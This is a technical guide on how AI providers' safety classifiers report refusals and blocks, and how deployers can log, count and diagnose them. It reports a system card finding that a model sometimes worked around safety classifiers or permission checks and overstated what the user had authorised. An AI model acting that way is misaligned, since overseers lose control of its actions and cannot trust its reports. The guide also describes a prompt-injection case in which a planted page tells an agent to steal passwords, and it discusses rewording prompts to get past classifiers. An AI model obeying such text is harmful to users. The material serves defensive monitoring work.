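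The names of error codes don't always show whether a request failed for safety reasons. OpenAI's API reference page *Cancel a response* lists `image_content_policy_violation`, which is clear enough, and `invalid_prompt`, which could refer to either forbidden content or bad formatting. It makes sense to log the full message with the code.

Many streams also break for reasons unrelated to safety. *Responses API with background=true returning generic "An error occurred" mid-stream* (2026), a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, describes a run of failures on 14 May 2026. The streams began normally, then ended with a generic error message containing an invitation to retry and a request ID for support. Nothing in the post points to a safety check. A deployer should count a broken stream as a safety block only if a code or reason supports that.

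### When the only sign is a delay

OpenAI's mildest intervention, holding back a stream while it runs additional checks (described in the first section), may produce no error. As of 23 November 2026, OpenAI's guide suggests showing a loading spinner during the wait but gives no error code for a request that fails the checks, so deployers can't tell from the guide what their software will receive.

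In June 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, saw a notice that their request needed additional safety checks, and another if OpenAI could not show the result. But for the API, OpenAI said only that requests might take longer. A deployer's users would get an explanation only if the deployer had worked out what was happening and written one.

Delays are difficult to interpret because busy servers cause them too, but comparing models may help a little. In June 2026, the account-wide checks that can follow a run of risky requests applied to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not to a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. If the invented agent's median wait for the first word rose from one second to six on Sol but stayed at one on Luna, the developer could reasonably suspect extra checks. The developer couldn't be sure, because a capacity problem could also affect only one model.

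The checks are temporary, but OpenAI gives no fixed duration, and new risky activity can extend them. Automatic retries could therefore prolong the delays if OpenAI counts each retry separately. For example, an agent that gives up on a request after 20 seconds and resends it up to three times could turn one delayed request about exploit code into four identical ones. A deployer can reduce this risk by allowing a longer wait before the first word and recording how often requests reach the time limit.

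### Safety checks on computer use

OpenAI's computer tool can also require the deployer's approval for a step. It lets a model operate a browser or desktop through screenshots, clicks and typing. The model returns a `computer_call`, a list of proposed actions, and the deployer's software carries them out and sends back a new screenshot.

A call may include a `pending_safety_checks` list. OpenAI's *ResponseComputerToolCallOutputItem.AcknowledgedSafetyCheck*, a page in its Java library reference, describes each check as having an ID, an optional code for its type and an optional message. To continue, the deployer sends the IDs back in an `acknowledged_safety_checks` field with its next request.

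Developers who don't know about this step can easily misread the resulting error. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported occasional HTTP 400 errors while an agent was controlling Windows. The error's `type` was `invalid_request_error` and its `code` was empty, so software that sorts errors by those two fields would treat it as a programming mistake. Only the error message mentioned a safety check. The same developer later found a pending check with the code `malicious_instructions` and asked how to acknowledge it.

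That code is an example of a safety signal that may not reflect any wrongdoing by the user. A web page can contain text written to take control of any agent that reads it, and a check for malicious instructions may be reacting to that text. Snapdo's *GPT-5.4 Computer Use Safety Checklist for Repeatable Agent Runs*, a blog post and a fairly weak source, attributes two more checks to OpenAI's guide, one for irrelevant domains and one for sensitive domains. Both would relate to the site the agent is visiting, which the user may not have chosen.

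Sample code can hide these signals. *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from Steel, which hosts browsers for agents, includes a starter program that acknowledges every check automatically. Steel tells developers to turn this off in production and require human approval. A team that copied the program and forgot that advice would approve actions OpenAI had flagged, and probably keep no record of them.

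OpenAI's own samples are more careful. As of November 2026, the basic example in its computer use guide stops when safety checks are pending, and the company advises adding a human approval step only if the application can handle it. A desktop example in its integration guide also stops when a safety check comes up. A deployer should log the check's code and message before a person decides whether to approve it, since an approved check leaves no error.

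The model may also pause for user confirmation without any safety check. In another 2025 forum thread, *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, a developer's agent got stuck because the model's reasoning summary mentioned confirming an action with the user, but the list of pending checks was empty, so there was nothing to acknowledge. OpenAI's integration guide now advises deployers to pass the question on to the user when the model returns a clarifying question instead of a tool call.

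Deployers may also see fewer of these checks as they change how they build agents. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends letting the model write code that operates the interface, with the older computer tool as an alternative. The model sends this code in an ordinary function call, whereas the fields described above belong to computer calls. OpenAI's example for the newer method doesn't check for those fields, and a deployer that switches may not get an equivalent warning elsewhere.

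### Block reasons in Gemini and Bedrock

Google's Gemini API has traditionally reported blocks inside successful responses. In the 2025 version of its `generateContent` method, a blocked prompt returned a `blockReason` and no candidates (Google's term for the model's answers). Code that tried to read the first candidate without checking for a block would fail with an error that looked like a bug. If a filter stopped the output rather than the prompt, the candidate included a `finishReason` such as `SAFETY`.

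`SAFETY` meant that the cause was one of the rated harm categories, and the ratings could show which one. `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` marked material that Google forbids more generally, `BLOCKLIST` marked forbidden terms, and `OTHER` gave the deployer no specific reason. A separate finish reason, `RECITATION`, meant that the output resembled existing material too closely. This is mainly a copyright concern, so counting it as abuse would be a mistake.

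Google's newer Interactions API returns an error with a short reason code when it blocks content. A deployer that switches to it from the older interface has to detect blocks in its error handler instead of in the response fields, or its recorded count of blocks could drop to zero.

Bedrock customers can set up a guardrail, a configurable filter for prompts and outputs. In 2025, when a guardrail intervened, Bedrock's Converse API, a common format for models from different developers, returned the stop reason `guardrail_intervened` and a message the customer had written in advance. An agent that didn't check the stop reason could treat a message such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" as the model's own answer and pass it to the next step. The API also had a separate stop reason, `content_filtered`, which code checking only for `guardrail_intervened` would miss.

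Customers could request a trace, a record of what the guardrail detected. For a content filter, the trace showed the category and a confidence level from none to high. For a forbidden word or personal data, it showed the matching text. If the invented company blocked the names of its unreleased products and a user's document mentioned one, an engineer could read the name in the trace and fix the problem in minutes.

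Guardrail results describe the customer's own rules, so they reveal nothing about what AWS's separate abuse detection has found.

Deployers can also reach Claude on Bedrock through an endpoint that takes the same requests as Anthropic's own API. Anthropic says this endpoint opened to all Bedrock customers in April 2026. Refusals there should appear in `stop_reason`, with Anthropic's categories, so a company that uses both routes would need two sets of checks for its Bedrock traffic.

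### One refusal in the log

The library question from the first section shows how much a deployer can record. This time the agent runs on a Claude model, and its fourth request includes a fetched page with working exploit code. Anthropic's classifier stops the request before the model writes anything.

A careful deployer might save the following record, in which the values are invented:

| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
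|---|---|---|
| HTTP status | 200 | Response |
| Request ID | A string to quote to support | Response header |
| Model | `claude-fable-5-1` | Response |
| `stop_reason` | `refusal` | Response |
| Category | `cyber` | `stop_details` |
| Explanation | A sentence about possible cyber harm | `stop_details` |
| Tokens (word fragments) | 18,400 in, 0 out | Response |
| Time and time zone | 14:02:11 UTC | Deployer's server |
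| User and task | Pseudonymous user 4821, task 77 | Deployer's server |
| Step | 4 | Deployer's server |
| Parts of the prompt | System prompt, tools, user message, search results, fetched page | Deployer's server |

Zero output tokens mean that the classifier acted before the model produced anything, so the refusal must concern the 18,400 input tokens rather than anything Claude wrote in this response. The API response doesn't show which input tokens caused the refusal, and the user wrote perhaps 20 of them.

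The record also omits how confident the classifier was and whether the refusal counts towards a threshold on the company's account. A borderline result on a security article and a near-certain detection of malware would produce the same fields. The last four rows exist only because the company wrote code to save them. If it had saved only the API response, it would have a category and a sentence but would not know who the user was or what the agent had been reading.

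Support teams will want some of the same details. Anthropic asks for the request ID if a reworded request keeps getting declined in the `reasoning_extraction` category. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks clearly benign or authorized requests, it asks for the exact message, the model and product, the time and time zone, the request ID if available, and a brief redacted description of the task. A deployer can't reconstruct most of this later, so it has to log the details when the block happens.

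### What each signal reveals

The table compares the main signals by what a deployer needs in order to act on them. The Anthropic and OpenAI rows describe the interfaces mainly as of November 2026, and the Google and Amazon rows as of 2025.

Bedrock's guardrail trace is the most detailed, probably because the customer wrote the rules, so there is little reason to hide them. Providers' own safeguards return a category at most. The scores described in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide come from a separate model and don't explain a `cyber_policy` error.

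| Signal | Is the category named? | Is the passage located? | Is there a score? | Is the classifier told apart from the model? | Is there an ID to quote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refusal | Usually, one of five | No | No | Yes, for now | Request ID |
| OpenAI `cyber_policy` error | Cybersecurity only | No | No | Yes | Request ID, if available |
| OpenAI delayed or stopped stream | No | No | No | No code documented | Request ID, if available |
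| OpenAI computer-use check | Sometimes, in an optional code | Only the computer call | No | Yes | Check ID |
| Gemini block | For rated harm categories | No | Probability levels, where ratings are on | Yes | Response ID |
| Bedrock guardrail | Yes, in the trace | For words and personal data | Confidence levels for content filters | Yes | AWS request ID |

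## Signals lost in fallbacks, batches and intermediaries

The refusal in that log was easy to find because no model answered the request. Many deployers would rather give the user an answer, so they set up a fallback that sends refused requests to a different model. When the fallback succeeds, the response looks normal to any code that checks only the stop reason. Batch jobs, agent frameworks and cloud platforms can also hide refusals that the provider reported.

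### What a fallback response contains

Anthropic's API can automatically retry a refused request. As of 24 November 2026, deployers can add a `fallbacks` parameter that either names up to three models or is set to `"default"`, which lets Anthropic choose the model based on the refusal category. Only a classifier refusal triggers the retry, and the API still returns rate limit and server errors to the deployer as usual.

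Suppose the agent sends its request containing the exploit write-up to Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The classifier stops the request before Fable 5 produces any output. The API then runs it on Opus 4.8 within the same call and returns a single response to the company. The table compares that response with a plain refusal and with a later turn of the same conversation.

| Field | Refusal, no fallback | Refusal, then fallback | Later turn |
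|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP status | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| `model` | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| `stop_reason` | `refusal` | `end_turn` | `end_turn` |
| `stop_details` | Category and explanation | null | null |
| `fallback` block in `content` | None | Present, with the category | None |
| `usage.iterations` | Not needed | `message` for Fable 5, `fallback_message` for Opus 4.8 | `fallback_message` for Opus 4.8 only |

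In the third column, `stop_reason` and `stop_details` both look like those of an ordinary answer. (If Opus 4.8 had called a tool, the stop reason would be `tool_use`.) The refusal is still recorded in the `fallback` block and in `usage.iterations`. The `fallback` block lists the model that declined, the model that took over and, in a `trigger` field, the refusal category, but it omits the explanatory sentence. `usage.iterations` lists every attempt with its model and token counts. In Anthropic's example, the Fable 5 entry has 535 input tokens and no output, and the Opus 4.8 entry has 412 input tokens and 264 output tokens.

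Code that keeps only the text from `content` discards the block and loses the category. This can also break the conversation, because Anthropic wants the block sent back in its original position on the next turn. The API uses the block to validate the models' reasoning on either side of it, and rejects a request that includes reasoning from both sides but omits the block.

The `trigger` field is fairly new. In Anthropic's version of 16 June 2026, the block listed the two models but not the reason for the switch, so the category was lost when a fallback succeeded. The November examples also send a newer beta header, dated 1 July. Deployers still using the June header should check whether they receive `trigger`.

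Fallbacks help the many users whose harmless requests the classifiers stop, but they make abuse harder to see. The user from the first section who asks for attack code 40 times a day might get 40 refusals from Fable 5. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also refuse some of these requests, but those responses are ordinary refusals. When it answers, the request looks successful in the company's log. If Anthropic counts the refused attempts towards the account's threshold, the company might first learn of them from a warning email.

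### Later turns with no fallback block

For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends any request in the conversation that includes `fallbacks` straight to the model that took over. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. These turns carry no `fallback` block because no model declined them. In June, sticky routing applied only to requests without streaming, but it now applies to streaming requests too.

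If a user has one refusal and then sends 29 more messages within the hour, counting `fallback` blocks gives 1 and counting `fallback_message` entries gives 30. The first number is closer to a count of flags. But Fable 5 never ran on the 29 later messages, so its classifiers presumably didn't check them, and the count would stay at 1 even if the user's requests got worse. The routing is also best-effort. The API may try Fable 5 again at any time and produce a new refusal, so two users who behave identically could end up with different counts.

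Sticky turns complicate one of Anthropic's recommendations. It suggests recording one event for each refusal and one for each response served by a fallback model, then setting an alert on the gap between the two counts. A growing gap should mean that more users are getting refusals and no answer. But a sticky turn adds a served response without adding a refusal, so the 29 sticky turns above could cancel out 29 unanswered refusals elsewhere. Counting sticky turns separately would be safer.

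### The fields to log

For each response from Claude, a deployer that uses fallbacks should save:

- the model it requested and the `model` field of the response
- `stop_reason`
- `type`, `category`, `explanation` and `recommended_model` from `stop_details`, where present
- `from.model`, `to.model`, `trigger.type` and `trigger.category` from every `fallback` block
- the whole `usage.iterations` array, including each entry's `type`, `model` and token counts
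- the request ID, user, task and step, as in the earlier record.

Software can then work out what happened. If `stop_reason` is `refusal`, no model answered. Otherwise, a `fallback_message` entry means that a fallback model answered. If there is also a `message` entry for the requested model, that model declined this turn. If there isn't, the turn was sticky. When the fallback model is overloaded or over its rate limit, the API skips the attempt, returns the original refusal and may name a model to try directly in `recommended_model`, which can help explain why a request that should have fallen back didn't.

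The token counts can also show whether the classifier stopped the first model before or after it began writing. Without streaming, the API leaves out any partial output from that model, so the only sign that it had written something is a nonzero output count in its entry.

Streaming makes the `model` field less reliable. If the classifier stops Fable 5 partway through an answer, the stream's opening event has already listed Fable 5 as the model, so a logger that reads only that event will attribute Opus 4.8's text to Fable 5. The documentation is inconsistent about refusals that come before any output. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a worked example published by Anthropic, says the stream then contains no fallback event, but Anthropic's main page a week later put the `fallback` block first in the content. Both point to `usage.iterations`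 at the end of the stream, so it makes sense to rely on that.

Bricken and colleagues also warn against basing usage statistics on the model a deployer requested. If a tenth of the invented company's Fable requests fell back to Opus, a chart based on requests would attribute Opus's answers to Fable. A drop in quality might then look like a problem with Fable when the cause was a rise in refusals.

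An agent may hand part of a task to a subagent, which makes its own calls to the model. The `fallbacks` setting doesn't carry over to calls made from inside a tool, and a refusal moves only the agent that received it to the fallback model. The invented agent might ask a subagent to check a library for known flaws, get an empty result after a refusal and tell the user that it found none. The main agent's last response would have a normal stop reason even though the user got a wrong answer about security. Retry buttons and background workers can cause similar gaps if they build their own requests and leave out `fallbacks`.

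### Batch jobs that count refusals as successes

Deployers can send large jobs as a batch and collect the results later. In Anthropic's Message Batches API, a refused item comes back with `result.type` set to `succeeded`, because the API processed it. The refusal appears one level down, in the item's `stop_reason`.

If the company summarised 10,000 code files overnight and the classifiers refused 300, the job report would show 10,000 successes. The company might not notice the 300 missing summaries until someone looked for one. Anthropic warned in June that `stop_details` could be null for batch items. By November, batch results carried the same details as other responses, so older batch code may be ignoring a category that the results now include.

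A batch item that includes the `fallbacks` parameter returns an error, so a team that copies its normal request settings into a batch job will get errors unrelated to safety, while real refusals still count as successes. To retry refused items, the deployer has to pick them out and send them to another model. It should keep each original refusal linked to its retry, or the new result will replace the only record of the refusal.

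### Frameworks that rename or raise the refusal

Many deployers read API responses through a framework that translates responses from several providers into a common format. The framework can give a refusal a different name from the one the provider used.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) develops Inspect, a tool for testing models and agents. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks* (November 2026), Inspect reports a Claude refusal as `content_filter`. Searching Inspect's logs for the stop reason `refusal` would therefore find nothing. Inspect keeps the original category and explanation in `stop_details`.

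Inspect usefully records which model served each answer, and it gives a sticky turn an empty chain of handoffs so that users can recognise it. But its documentation says that Anthropic doesn't report the category when a fallback succeeds. That was true in June, but it conflicts with the `trigger` field that Anthropic now documents. UK AISI probably wrote this for the earlier format. A deployer could likewise lose the category by using a library that hasn't been updated for the current API.

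Refusals can also distort test results. By default, an Inspect agent stops when it gets a refusal, and the task usually scores zero, as if the agent had tried and failed. If an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks and gets refusals on 12 of the others, it scores 70%, even though it solved about 80% of the tasks it was allowed to attempt. Inspect's `fail_on_refusal` option raises an error instead, which makes the refusals visible.

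Strands Agents, an agent framework, keeps separate stop reasons for a classifier's refusal, filtered content and a guardrail's intervention, so developers can tell them apart by the stop reason alone. In *llm-anthropic 0.28*, Willison (2026) added a `ClaudeRefusal` exception to his software for using Claude models. An uncaught exception is hard to overlook, but agent programs often catch every exception and retry. A program that does this would treat a refusal as another failed attempt. UK AISI warns that a broad exception handler can catch and hide the refusal error when an agent runs in the same process as Inspect.

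### Clouds and gateways

Companies can buy Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The signals they see about classifier flags and enforcement depend on who operates the service and which interface they use, and the options changed during 2026.

| Route to Claude | Server-side fallback in June | In November | Where a refusal appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Yes | Yes | `stop_reason`, or the fallback fields |
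| Claude Platform on AWS | Yes | Not listed | As on the Claude API |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Not yet launched | Yes | As on the Claude API |
| Amazon Bedrock, Messages endpoint | No | Not listed | `stop_reason` and `stop_details` |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | No | Not listed | `stop_reason` |
| Microsoft Foundry | No | Not listed | `stop_reason` |

Claude Platform on AWS is easy to confuse with Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* (November 2026) explains that Anthropic runs the first service, with Amazon handling login and billing, while AWS runs Bedrock. Claude Platform on AWS uses the same response format as Anthropic's own API, and most beta features work there. Anthropic's fallback page mentioned the service in June but not in November, so customers should test whether `fallbacks` still works there before relying on it.

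On Bedrock, the customer has to retry a refused request. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* (June 2026) shows a refusal with its stop reason, category and explanation intact. Customers can also request a token that makes the retry cheaper if they use it within five minutes. The sample refusal reports one output token even though its content is empty, while Anthropic's example reports zero. A deployer that identified refusals by looking for zero output tokens would miss the Bedrock one.

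The final column's entries for Google's own service and Foundry are inferred. In June, Anthropic recommended its SDK middleware for both services. This software runs on the deployer's side, works on any platform, and retries requests that were refused. It has to detect a refusal before it can retry, so the stop reason must reach the deployer's software. It's less certain that every detail arrives with it.

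Refusals can be easier to find on a platform that doesn't retry them, because every refusal reaches the deployer as a refusal and can only be lost in the deployer's own code. If that code retries the request, it might overwrite the refusal with the second response. The middleware avoids this by adding a `fallback` block where one model takes over from another.

The interface can also change how a classifier refusal appears, so a company that moves from Bedrock's Messages endpoint to its Converse API should check what refusals look like there before reusing its old detection code.

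A gateway such as OpenRouter gives deployers one API for models from many providers, so it has to translate all their stop reasons into one scheme. In 2025, OpenRouter reduced them to a short common list that included `content_filter`, and put the provider's original value in a second field, `native_finish_reason`. A deployer that saved only the common value couldn't tell which provider's mechanism had stopped the response. The second field holds only a stop reason, so the category, the `fallback` block and `usage.iterations` would each need a separate place. A deployer can reliably find out what a gateway passes on only by comparing its response with one from the provider's own API.

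### Refusals in the cost records

Deployers can also notice refusals through their bills. From 2 June 2026, Anthropic didn't charge for requests to its own API that were refused before any output. On 24 September, it resumed charging on all platforms for refusals in the biology, competing-model and reasoning-extraction categories. If one of these refusals leads to a fallback, the deployer pays for both attempts.

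The refused request from the earlier log had 18,400 input tokens. At Claude Fable 5.1's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, a refusal of that size in a billed category would cost about 18 cents, ignoring any discount for cached text. A few of these would go unnoticed in the monthly bill. But if the badly worded system prompt from the previous section caused 10,000 such refusals a day, the daily cost would be about $1,840, and the finance department might notice before the engineers did.

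Cost records are much worse at revealing abuse. Cybersecurity refusals before output are still free, so a user asking for attack code adds nothing to the bill until a fallback model answers. The records also don't identify which charges come from refusals. Since 29 October, an Anthropic reporting service has let customers break down usage and cost by model, workspace and API key, among other things. A rise in refusals would probably appear there as more spending on input without a matching rise in output, but sending longer documents could produce the same pattern. A jump in costs on 24 September may reflect only the new billing rule.

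Deployers that estimate their own costs can underestimate them after a fallback. The main `usage` figures cover only the model that answered, so an estimate based on them omits a refused attempt that Anthropic billed. Inspect's cost estimates after a fallback also omit refusals that occur before any output, so a spending limit set in Inspect may allow more spending than the deployer intended.

In June, requests refused before any output didn't count toward rate limits, but by November they did. The first sign of a burst of refusals could therefore be rate-limit errors on harmless requests, and an engineer might respond by asking for a higher limit.

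### Testing that a refusal reaches the log

It would be a mistake to test all this by sending requests for malware, because each could add a real flag to the account. Anthropic's documentation includes example responses, and a deployer can feed edited copies of them through its own software without contacting the provider. A reasonable set of tests would check that:

1. A plain refusal with empty content creates one refusal event, with its category, user and task.
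2. A refusal with a null category and explanation does the same.
3. A successful fallback creates a refusal event and a fallback event, even though `stop_reason` is `end_turn`.
4. A sticky turn creates a fallback event but no new refusal.
5. A streamed response that a classifier stops midway still produces a complete record, including the last `usage.iterations`.
6. A batch item marked `succeeded` with the stop reason `refusal` counts as a refusal.
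7. A subagent's refusal appears under the same user and task as the main agent's work.
8. An alert based on these events reaches a person who is responsible for acting on it.

To see what a cloud platform or gateway does to a real response, the deployer needs at least one live refusal through each route it uses, because invented responses can't show this. A harmless request for a reasoning field in JSON output is a fairly safe way to get one, although it may not trigger a refusal every time and Anthropic will charge for it. On 14 October, Anthropic also began offering trace records of API requests in OpenTelemetry, a format that many monitoring tools can read. The same live refusal would show whether those records include the stop reason and category or just list the request as successful.

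## Finding what in the agent caused a flag

A deployer can often fix its agent after a refusal, but seldom from the provider's information alone. Anthropic reports a policy category, which may be null, but never the passage or step that caused the refusal, so the deployer has to work out the rest from its own records.

Finding what caused a flag is harder for agents than for simple chatbots because the classifiers check everything the model reads, and the user wrote very little of it. The notices users see may be even vaguer than the API fields. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point*, a weak source, reproduces a June 2026 notice from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The notice told the user only that the model's safety measures had "flagged something in this session".

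The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, another weak source, relays a complaint from Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling researcher, that Claude Code switched from Fable 5 to a weaker model on the first turn of nearly every session. In one of those sessions, he had written only "hello!" and the agent had read no files. If that's accurate, the greeting probably wasn't the cause. Claude Code sends its own instructions and tool descriptions with the first message, and the classifier may have flagged something in those.

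A deployer can use the same idea as a test by starting a new session and sending only a greeting. If the greeting gets a refusal, the cause is probably in what the agent sends every time.

### Recording where the text came from

The most useful preparation is to record where every item in the model's context came from. For each request, the invented company's server could save a list of the items it sent, along with each item's source, its size and the request in which it first appeared. A hash of each item (a short fingerprint computed from the text) would let the company find the same web page in other users' sessions without keeping extra copies.

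For the refused request in the earlier log, which had 18,400 input tokens, the list might look like this:

| Item | Source | First sent in request | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Company | 1 | 1,200 |
| Tool descriptions | Company and an outside supplier | 1 | 2,100 |
| Question about the library | User | 1 | 20 |
| Search results | Web search | 2 | 3,000 |
| Tool calls | Model | 2 to 4 | 80 |
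| Page with exploit code | Outside website | 4 | 12,000 |

The classifiers let requests 1 to 3 through, and almost everything new in request 4 came from the fetched page, so the page is the most likely cause. Comparing the last accepted request with the first refused one takes seconds and will probably find the cause more often than any statistics. It isn't proof, because the page may have triggered the classifier only in combination with earlier material. The comparison also doesn't help if the first request fails, and if a classifier stops the response partway, the cause may be in what the model was writing.

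Summaries can break this record. Many agents summarise a conversation when it gets too long, and some save notes to memory. If the model summarises the exploit page, a simple log will list the model as the source of the summary. The server should copy the origins of the source items to the new summary or note, so that an engineer can still trace the text to the website.

### Using the category

The refusal category shows where to look first. After a run of `cyber` refusals, an engineer would start with fetched pages, code and command output. For `reasoning_extraction`, the application builder's own instructions are the more likely cause. Anthropic's examples include instructions that ask for the `reasoning` field in JSON output mentioned earlier, similar fields in a tool's input, a section where the model writes its thinking before it answers, or a running log of its reasoning.

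Suppose the agent's tool for filing bug reports has a required field called `reasoning` with the description "write out your full reasoning". Every bug report then risks a refusal, whatever the user asked for. An engineer could replace the field with one called `evidence` that asks for the error message and the relevant line of code. Anthropic permits requests for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of the actions taken, as well as ordinary questions such as "why did you do that?" A deployer that wants to see how the model reasoned can have the API return summarised thinking in separate blocks.

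In this case the provider tells the deployer enough to fix the agent, giving a category, a list of likely causes and an acceptable alternative. Anthropic offers nothing as specific for the other four categories.

The repair works because it removes the request for verbatim reasoning. Renaming the field to `notes` without changing its description would leave that request in place. OpenAI likewise warned in June 2026 that changing a request's wording doesn't change whether it is allowed. It suggested narrowing the task to a defensive outcome and leaving out unnecessary exploit details, which changes what the user is asking for. Software that automatically rewords refused requests until one passes is a bad idea, because it would also help a user who wants malware. It would also look to the provider like an attempt to get around the classifier.

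### Refusals that keep coming back

Anthropic warns of "continued refusals" when a refused turn stays in the conversation history, and deployers can fix these too. If the invented agent leaves the exploit page in its context, the log could later show a `cyber` refusal in response to the user typing "thanks". Someone who examined only that request might think the classifier was broken. It makes more sense to find the first refusal in the session and check what was new in that request.

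*Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026) collects user reports of this pattern. The page is by an independent developer who sells a newsletter on the subject. In one report, an agent auditing a system printed a 17,000-line blocklist, which apparently set off the classifier. Other users reported that after one block, Claude Code blocked every later message in the session. The developer thinks the classifier becomes more sensitive as security terms accumulate. That may be right, but users would also see repeated blocks if a single large item stayed in the context.

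In an agent, the problem is often a tool result rather than something the user wrote, so deleting the user's last message would leave the exploit page in the history. Deleting only the page would cause a validation error, because the API requires a result for every tool call. The server can replace the page with a short note saying it was removed, or delete the call and the result together. Anthropic's sample code clears the whole conversation, which is simpler but loses the user's work. Even clearing the conversation won't help if the agent has saved part of the page to memory, because the next session will load it.

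### Comparing refused and normal sessions

Some causes become visible only when the company compares many sessions. Suppose it looks at 4,000 sessions from one week on one model. The agent used a tool that downloads pages from a vulnerability database in 448 of them, and classifiers refused at least one request in 48 of those sessions (10.7%). Classifiers refused at least one request in 12 of the other 3,552 sessions (0.34%).

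The refusal rate was about 32 times higher in sessions with the tool. Of the 60 refused sessions, 48 included it. We would expect about 7 if there were no connection, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the tool may still not be the cause, because people who look up vulnerabilities have different purposes from people who want a sorting function, and their requests might be refused even without the tool.

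The company can check this by sorting the sessions by task. The table shows two invented breakdowns that both add up to the figures above.

| Sessions | Refused, if the users' tasks are the cause | Refused, if the tool is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Security task, tool used | 48 of 400 (12%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |
| Security task, tool not used | 12 of 100 (12%) | 2 of 444 (0.5%) |
| Other task, tool used | 0 of 48 | 42 of 392 (11%) |
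| Other task, tool not used | 0 of 3,452 | 10 of 3,108 (0.3%) |

If the data match the middle column, removing the tool would inconvenience users without preventing any refusals. If they match the right-hand column, the tool's output is causing trouble even for people doing unrelated work. Real data would probably fall between the two.

A randomized trial would give a clearer answer. The server could return only the vulnerability's name, the affected versions and the version that fixes it in a random half of the sessions that call the tool. With 224 sessions in each half, the company would expect about 24 refused sessions in the half that gets full pages. The half that gets short entries should have about one if the full pages cause the refusals, or about 24 if the users' purposes do.

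In these comparisons, a tool should count only if the agent used it before the refusal. Long sessions involve more tools and more requests that could be refused, so it's best to compare sessions of similar length. Comparing sessions by the tools used may miss a bad tool description, because the agent sends descriptions with every request whether or not it uses the tool. To catch one, the company has to compare sessions with and without the description.

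Comparing the week before a repair with the week after can also mislead, because providers change their classifiers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, but the same question later got a normal answer. If a deployer had edited its prompt in between, the edit would have seemed to work. Running the old and new prompts over the same days avoids this problem.

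A change of model can have the same effect. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a developer reported that a software project had run without trouble for weeks, but every action failed after they moved it from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7.

When OpenAI returns an account-level error, the request that failed may be harmless, so the deployer has to compare the traffic leading up to the loss of access with earlier traffic.

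### Inspecting the suspect

When the comparisons point to a source, a person should read it. The trigger may look harmless. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warned that Base64 (a way of writing data as plain text), git commit hashes, hexadecimal strings and long system prompts with intricate conditional logic could trigger that model's weapons filters. Coding agents come across these all the time, and a single command that lists a project's history can return hundreds of commit hashes. Sonnet 4.5 is an older model, and newer classifiers may react differently. Still, if the agent doesn't need the hashes, the developer can remove them from the tool's output without affecting its work.

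An engineer could also resend the refused request several times, leaving out a different item each time. This can confirm a cause, but the repeats go through the same classifiers, may count as new flags and can look like probing. It's safer to do this rarely, and only with material that a reviewer has judged harmless. A separate test account may give different results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that work on the Opus safeguards includes considering trust signals from accounts.

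### Four causes that can look alike

A `cyber` refusal with no output could come from a malicious user, content planted by an outsider, a faulty agent or a mistaken classifier. The API response may be identical in all four cases.

| Cause | What the records might show | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | The harmful request appears in the user's own messages or files | Review the user's other tasks and restrict access if needed |
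| Injected content | New instructions appear first in a web page, email or file | Remove the content and check what the agent did after reading it |
| Faulty agent | The agent introduces a dangerous step that no one asked for | Change the prompt, tools or permissions |
| False positive | A reviewer finds nothing that breaks the policy | Remove any needless trigger and report the mistake |

A page about the library might contain invisible instructions for any agent that reads it to write and run a program that steals passwords. This attack is called prompt injection. If the agent starts to follow the instructions and a classifier stops it, the flag is correct even though the user has done nothing wrong.

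A faulty agent can cause a flag with no attacker involved. If asked whether a library is safe, the invented agent might write a working exploit to prove that it isn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports somewhat similar behaviour. While monitoring its internal use, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but that rate could mean nearly 20 cases a day at the invented company, which makes 200,000 requests a day.

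The record of origins helps separate these causes because it shows whether the user, an outside source or the model introduced the material. It can't settle every case. For example, a malicious user could put instructions on their own web page and ask the agent to read it, which would look like an injection. If several unrelated users loaded the page and got the same refusal, an injection is more likely.

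Content from any of these sources can trigger a false positive, so the record of origins can't be used to identify one. Someone has to compare the content with the provider's policy and what the user was trying to do.

### How often the classifiers are wrong

Anthropic's deliberately broad classifiers block some requests that are likely benign so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin". Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In June 2026, it also trained a new classifier to block a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier flagged benign requests more often in routine coding and debugging.

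Anthropic defines "false positive" inconsistently. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) applies the term to low-risk requests inside the safety margin. The September system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, which seems to exclude those requests. A deployer who sends a harmless request in the margin gets a refusal under either definition.

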